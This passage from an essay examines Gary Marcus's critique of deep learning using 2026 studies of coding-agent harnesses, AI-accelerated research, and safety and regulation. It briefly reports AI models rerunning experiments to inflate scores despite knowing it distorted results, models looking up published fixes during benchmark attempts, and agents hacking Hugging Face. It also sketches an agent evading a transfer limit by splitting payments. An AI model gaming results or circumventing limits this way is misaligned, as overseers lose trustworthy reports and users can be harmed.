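No harness was best for every model. Changing the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, no more than rerunning the same setup did. Changing the model changed 26%. Forty-five tasks are too few to detect small differences, so Liu and Han also ran four of the models on up to 445 other tasks. Claude Code's average lead over mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. The lead was about two points with Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5, but that could be chance.

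Other groups got similar results. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with three other harnesses on 58 chains of coding tasks, and none of the three improved the score of any of the four models. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the harness explained 0.3% of the variation in which attempts succeeded, and the model explained 2.7%. Most of the rest came from differences between tasks and from chance. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found gaps of up to eight points between harnesses running the same model. Token use per solved task varied far more, by a factor of up to 40 between harnesses.

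Some studies have reported larger effects. Liu and Han cite one in which five harnesses running the same model differed by 27 points. But one of those harnesses scored 19% with a minimal connection to the test and 73% with a full one, so part of the gap may come from how well the researchers connected each harness to the test.

There are exceptions, since conventional code can matter a lot when it makes up for a specific weakness. With one Qwen model, OpenCode did eight to nine points worse than the other two harnesses, apparently because it didn't prompt the model to continue when an answer hit the length limit. In another study that Liu and Han cite, software for managing the conversation nearly doubled a small model's score when the model could take in only 20,000 tokens at a time.

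These results are strong evidence against the idea that hundreds of branch points make Claude Code good. They are weaker evidence against hybrids in general, because mini-SWE-agent also lets the model run programs and so counts as neurosymbolic by Marcus's definition. He could say that a hundred lines of symbolic code are enough, but then the differences between coding agents would come mainly from their networks, which is close to what his opponents believe.

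### Different models, fewer tools

The opposite experiment keeps the harness and changes the model. In *SWE-Serve*, Williams, Farris and colleagues (2026) ran 11 models in mini-SWE-agent on 53 tasks from the software that runs LLMs for users. The best two models solved 75% of the tasks and the worst solved 35%. Most of these models are close in age, so the spread shows how much the network matters, but not how much networks have improved.

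There is less evidence on older and newer versions of the same model. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 passed 35 or 36 of Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks, and its successor, Opus 5.5, passed 36 or 37. This small difference is weak evidence that progress has stalled, because every model in their first round of tests had failed the same eight tasks, which left little room for improvement. A better test would use models released several years apart and tasks that the newest ones still often fail.

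Liu and Han also removed tools from Claude Opus 5 and tried it in a year-old version of Claude Code.

| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | Tasks passed, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged, three runs | 36, 35, 35 |
| Without file-editing tools, two runs | 36, 37 |
| Without the command line | 34 |
| Version from September 2025 | 34 |

Without file-editing tools, the model made its changes through the command line. Removing the command line is more interesting because the model then couldn't run the code it was repairing, yet it fixed almost as many bugs. It could still read and edit files, so the network wasn't working alone. A year of work on the harness also made hardly any difference to the number of bugs fixed.

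This doesn't carry over to every task. Running code clearly helps with long, exact procedures, such as the larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Similarly, an experienced programmer can often fix a bug by reading the code, but few people can multiply 20-digit numbers in their heads.

Tools can also raise a score by letting a model look up the answer instead of working it out. In Liu and Han's early runs, the models had internet access, and DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts. Of those 312 attempts, 96% passed, compared with 71% of the attempts that never used the network. Anyone who compares scores with and without tools, as Marcus did with Grok 4, needs to know whether the model used the tools to calculate the answer or to look it up.

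None of these experiments measures what symbolic tools contribute during training. Marra and colleagues note that solvers and proof checkers also supply training signals, and DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a simple program that graded its answers. A trained network might work without such a program only because one helped to train it. To test this, a developer would have to train the same network with and without automatic checkers, at the same cost, and publish both results.

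### Possible findings and what they favour

| Possible finding | Position it favours | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A capable network contains exact variables, and they explain its behaviour | Implementational connectionism | Researchers have found only approximate ones |
| Its variables are graded or affected by content | Revisionist connectionism | Fits most results so far, on short tasks |
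| It contains nothing like a variable | Eliminative connectionism | Contradicted on simple tasks |
| Networks learn variables from data alone | The critics' account of the mind, but not their advice to build variables in | Found on simple tasks |
| Most models do better in an elaborate harness than in a minimal one | Marcus's explanation of Claude Code | No consistent gain on coding tasks |
| Newer models beat older ones in the same harness | Better networks as the main source of progress | Models differ widely, but few tests compare generations |
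| Performance collapses when a model can't run code | The advice to add symbolic tools | True of long exact puzzles, but not of the hard bug fixes |
| A network without tools carries out long procedures as reliably as a program | The critics' opponents | Not found |
| Hand-built knowledge or world models improve a system across many kinds of task | The rest of Marcus's 2020 programme | Shown only in narrow cases, such as robots moving blocks |
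| A network trained without automatic checkers reasons as well as one trained with them | The critics' opponents | No direct comparison at the scale of leading models |

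## What does the critique imply for AI timelines and safety?

The critique gives some reason to expect AGI later than its developers do, but it doesn't show when AGI will arrive, and it gives no reason to think that today's systems are safe. It doesn't follow that AGI must be far off because networks lack something, or that AI can't be very dangerous because AGI is far off, though people often draw both conclusions from the critique.

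### Does a missing part mean a long wait?

The claim that deep learning is missing a component supports long AGI timelines only if three further premises hold: AGI requires that component, ordinary training won't produce it, and engineers can't add it soon. Similar premises have proved false before, though for goals more modest than AGI.

In October 2025, many people in the industry thought AI agents wouldn't do serious work until they became 100 times more reliable or could keep learning on the job. Two months later, programmers were handing whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, could find no progress on any of the supposed blockers in between. He argues that more data and computing power made errors at each step rare enough that delegating a well-specified task was quicker than doing it, even though the original limitations remained.

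Training has supplied other parts, including the variables that small networks learned from examples, and it may have supplied the ability to learn from practice. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that two Gemini 4 models and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. One game is weak evidence about learning a job, but critics had treated learning from practice as a major obstacle. Engineers can also add a part quickly, as OpenAI did when it gave ChatGPT a Python interpreter within about a year of its release.

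Three of the ten limitations Marcus listed in January 2018 still stand almost nine years later, and critics have had no reliable way to tell in advance which limitations would be overcome. The critique should make forecasters less confident in short AI timelines, but it can't establish that timelines are long.

### Marcus's timelines

In 2022 Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk that AGI would not arrive by 2029. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he called AGI "increasingly unlikely" in the near term and wrote that reliable AI would probably need "genuinely new ideas". His later forecasts cover shorter periods. Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü* reports that he told a technology conference in Dubai in December 2026 that AGI would not arrive in 2027 because current systems lack reliability and deep understanding.

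His reasons have hardly changed, but the period he rules out has shrunk from seven years to one. He hasn't retracted the earlier forecast and may still expect to be right about 2029, but a forecast for a single year doesn't help a government decide what to prepare for by 2032.

Marcus also made a more useful prediction in the 2025 article. He expected extra "reasoning" time to help with mathematics and coding, where developers can generate large amounts of checked training data, but not to work well in the open-ended real world. Much of the evidence from 2026 fits this prediction.

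### Two findings about AI research

The best evidence for short timelines is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power didn't explain the speedup, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

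If that is right, critics have to shorten their own estimates. Missing ideas that would take ten years to find at the old pace would take five at twice that pace. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, which would reduce the ten years to between about nine and three and a half. The estimate falls to 1.4 times, or about seven years, when METR includes other companies' models. All of this assumes that the missing ideas can be found by the kind of research that AI has been speeding up.

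The pace might also keep rising, because better AI could speed up the research that produces still better AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that a "naive extrapolation" of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) draws a similar conclusion, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. METR found no obvious bottlenecks, but outsiders can't properly check its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

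A month earlier, Epoch AI had published evidence supporting the critics. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. Neither had been trained on the paper describing the human method.

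On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for the method's much slower training and excluded gains from repeated runs. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Two newer models, which had probably trained on the paper, still failed to match the human method.

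The two findings are compatible. An AI that can't invent a training method can still write the code and run the experiments for a person who can. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly reports that agents now make progress on research tasks whose results are easy to check, but that much of AI research isn't like that. So a system that lacks some ability may still help people work out how to add it.

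Neither finding directly tests the claim about symbols. Sol and Fable 5 could handle variables well enough to write working training code, but they lacked a good idea and an honest account of their results. Nobody has shown that explicit rules would have given them either. Owen and Bye also stress that recent models score far better than models of a year ago would have.

### Danger without general intelligence

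A system can do harm without being general. It needs access to something that matters, and enough users or attempts for rare failures to add up. If agents carry out ten million tasks a day and delete the wrong files in one of every 100,000, that is 100 wrong deletions a day. Marcus made this argument in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023) about what he called mediocre AI, which is unreliable but widely used.

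Unreliability is also a weak defence against people who mean harm. A hospital can't use a diagnostic system that works 2% of the time, but a criminal whose hacking agent works 2% of the time can break into 20 of 1,000 targets. *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026) lists phishing, disinformation, fake pornography and a wave of hacking in October among the harms of generative AI. Marcus thinks one could already argue that the technology has done more harm than good. That judgement depends on benefits as well as harms, and his list doesn't measure either. But it does show that the leading sceptic about AGI isn't reassured by its absence. OpenAI's agents, which weren't AGI, also hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in 2026.

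Limited ability reduces some dangers. An AI that loses track of a long plan is less likely to carry out one that threatens a whole country. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July were low. METR also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, so that assessment may not hold for many more generations of models.

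### Could explicit rules make AI safer?

Critics also propose that machines represent people, actions and harm explicitly. Engineers could then write down a rule such as "for every person x and every action a, don't do a if it would harm x," and a separate program could check each proposed action against it. The rule needs the variable x because it has to protect people a robot has never met. Training alone doesn't produce a rule that anyone can inspect. In *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis discuss Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids injuring a human being. Such a law is useless in a machine that can't work out what counts as harm.

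*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, develops a similar idea. Their design has three parts: a model of how the world responds to actions, a precise definition of what is safe, and a verifier that tries to prove that the AI's behaviour will meet that definition. In a chemical plant, the model would predict temperatures and the definition might set a limit of 200°C. The AI could change the controls only if the verifier proved that the temperature would stay below the limit, or that the chance of exceeding it was small enough.

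This works much better for temperatures than for harm. A surgeon cuts people open to help them, and refusing to answer a medical question can hurt someone. A usable definition of harm would need much of the common sense that Cyc's designers never finished writing down.

A checker also enforces only the rules that somebody wrote down. If a bank forbids its agent to transfer more than £1,000 without approval, the agent can make two transfers of £600. A daily limit would close that gap, but it wouldn't stop an email that persuades a customer to send the money themselves. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson makes the related point that a proof applies to a model of the world. If the model of a chemical plant leaves out a faulty valve, the plant can still explode even though the proof is correct.

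Networks have become fairly good at applying rules that nobody has formalised. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described permitted and forbidden content in plain English, had an LLM generate examples, and trained other networks on them to screen prompts and answers. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. That undermines the claim that a network can't use a concept like harm without an explicit definition. But the classifiers are far from a guarantee, because a determined attacker can keep trying.

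A system can rely mostly on learned models and still have a guarantee. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose having a powerful AI write both a program and a proof that the program is safe. A small, trusted checker then verifies the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI. Mathematicians relied on the same arrangement in 2026 when they accepted AI-written proofs that Lean had checked. This arrangement is a good way to protect a payment system or a power station's controls, but nobody knows what theorem to prove for an assistant that gives advice about a divorce.

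### What Marcus wants governments to do

Marcus combines doubts about AGI with support for strict regulation. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and told a US Senate committee that AI needed safety reviews like those for new drugs. His position in autumn 2026 was similar. On 29 September, the day technology executives met President Trump, he argued that self-regulation was not enough (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). A week later he warned that AI would cost lives and called the White House's safety framework insufficient (Moriarty, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, 2026). In Dubai he called for global regulation modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (Haberler, *New York Üniversitesi profesörü Gary Marcus, 2027'de AGI'ye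 ulaşılamayacağını söyledi*, 2026).

He also favoured a pause on generative AI, but disagreed with people who claim that no AI can be controlled. These views are consistent, because if the problem lies in how LLMs work, it makes sense to stop deploying them and hope that a different design will be easier to control. That hope is reasonable, but the evidence for it so far comes from small or specialised systems. Nobody has built a hybrid with explicit safety rules that can do what a leading LLM does.

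Drug regulators make a company prove its product is safe before selling it. Applying that rule to AI would be a big change, and it would require good tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. People can also use a general-purpose model for almost anything, whereas a drug has a few intended uses.

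Other sceptics have reached the opposite conclusion about risk. LeCun told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S.", and he opposed a Californian bill to regulate the largest models. Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that being intelligent doesn't give a machine a desire for power. His point is fair, but a person who wants power could still use a hacking agent to get it. Marcus and LeCun largely agree about what LLMs lack, but they disagree about regulation because they differ on how much damage flawed systems can do and whether companies will prevent it voluntarily.

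### Planning for both possibilities

Planners can act without first deciding whether the critics are right. Suppose a precaution costs £1 billion and would prevent £20 billion of damage if AI advances quickly. It is worth buying if the chance of rapid progress is above 5%, so even someone who is 90% sure that the critics are right should buy it. The same reasoning applies to any precaution that costs much less than the damage it would prevent.

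| Action | If the missing parts take decades | If AI closes the gap within a few years |
|---|---|---|
| Require a person's approval before agents do anything irreversible | Limits damage from unreliable agents | Still helps, if people can judge what they are approving |
| Improve basic computer security | Stops many of today's attacks | Slows down more capable attackers |
| Give outside evaluators access to companies' internal data | Shows that progress is slow | Gives early warning |
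| Prepare the legal and technical means to halt training | Probably never used | Could be essential |
| Fund formal checking of AI systems | Leaves time to extend it to harder problems | Only the simplest uses will be ready |
| Pause generative AI now | Prevents some harm but gives up real benefits | Buys time, if other countries comply |

Human approval, better security, outside access and preparations for a halt make sense whatever the timeline. Formal checking does too, as long as nobody relies on it to solve the whole problem. An immediate pause, however, would have large downsides, and the case for it depends heavily on the timeline. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, cites METR's findings in calling for an almost immediate halt. Marcus can support a pause without expecting AGI soon, but he then has to show that present harms outweigh present benefits.

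Beyond these shared precautions, someone who trusts the critics should spend more on alternatives to LLMs and shouldn't cut staff because they expect AI to replace them soon. Someone who expects rapid progress should worry more about the models companies use internally before any public release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* warns that faster research could outpace efforts to measure what models can do and to develop safeguards, though it adds that progress could also slow down.

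New evidence could settle some of this fairly soon. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, tried to identify evidence that would show how far AI can automate its own development, and Epoch plans to repeat its test. If a model invents a method as good as a human one it has never seen, and reports its results honestly, planners should give short timelines much more weight. If models keep speeding up on well-defined tasks for several years but still can't do this, the critics' expectation of a long wait will look much more plausible.
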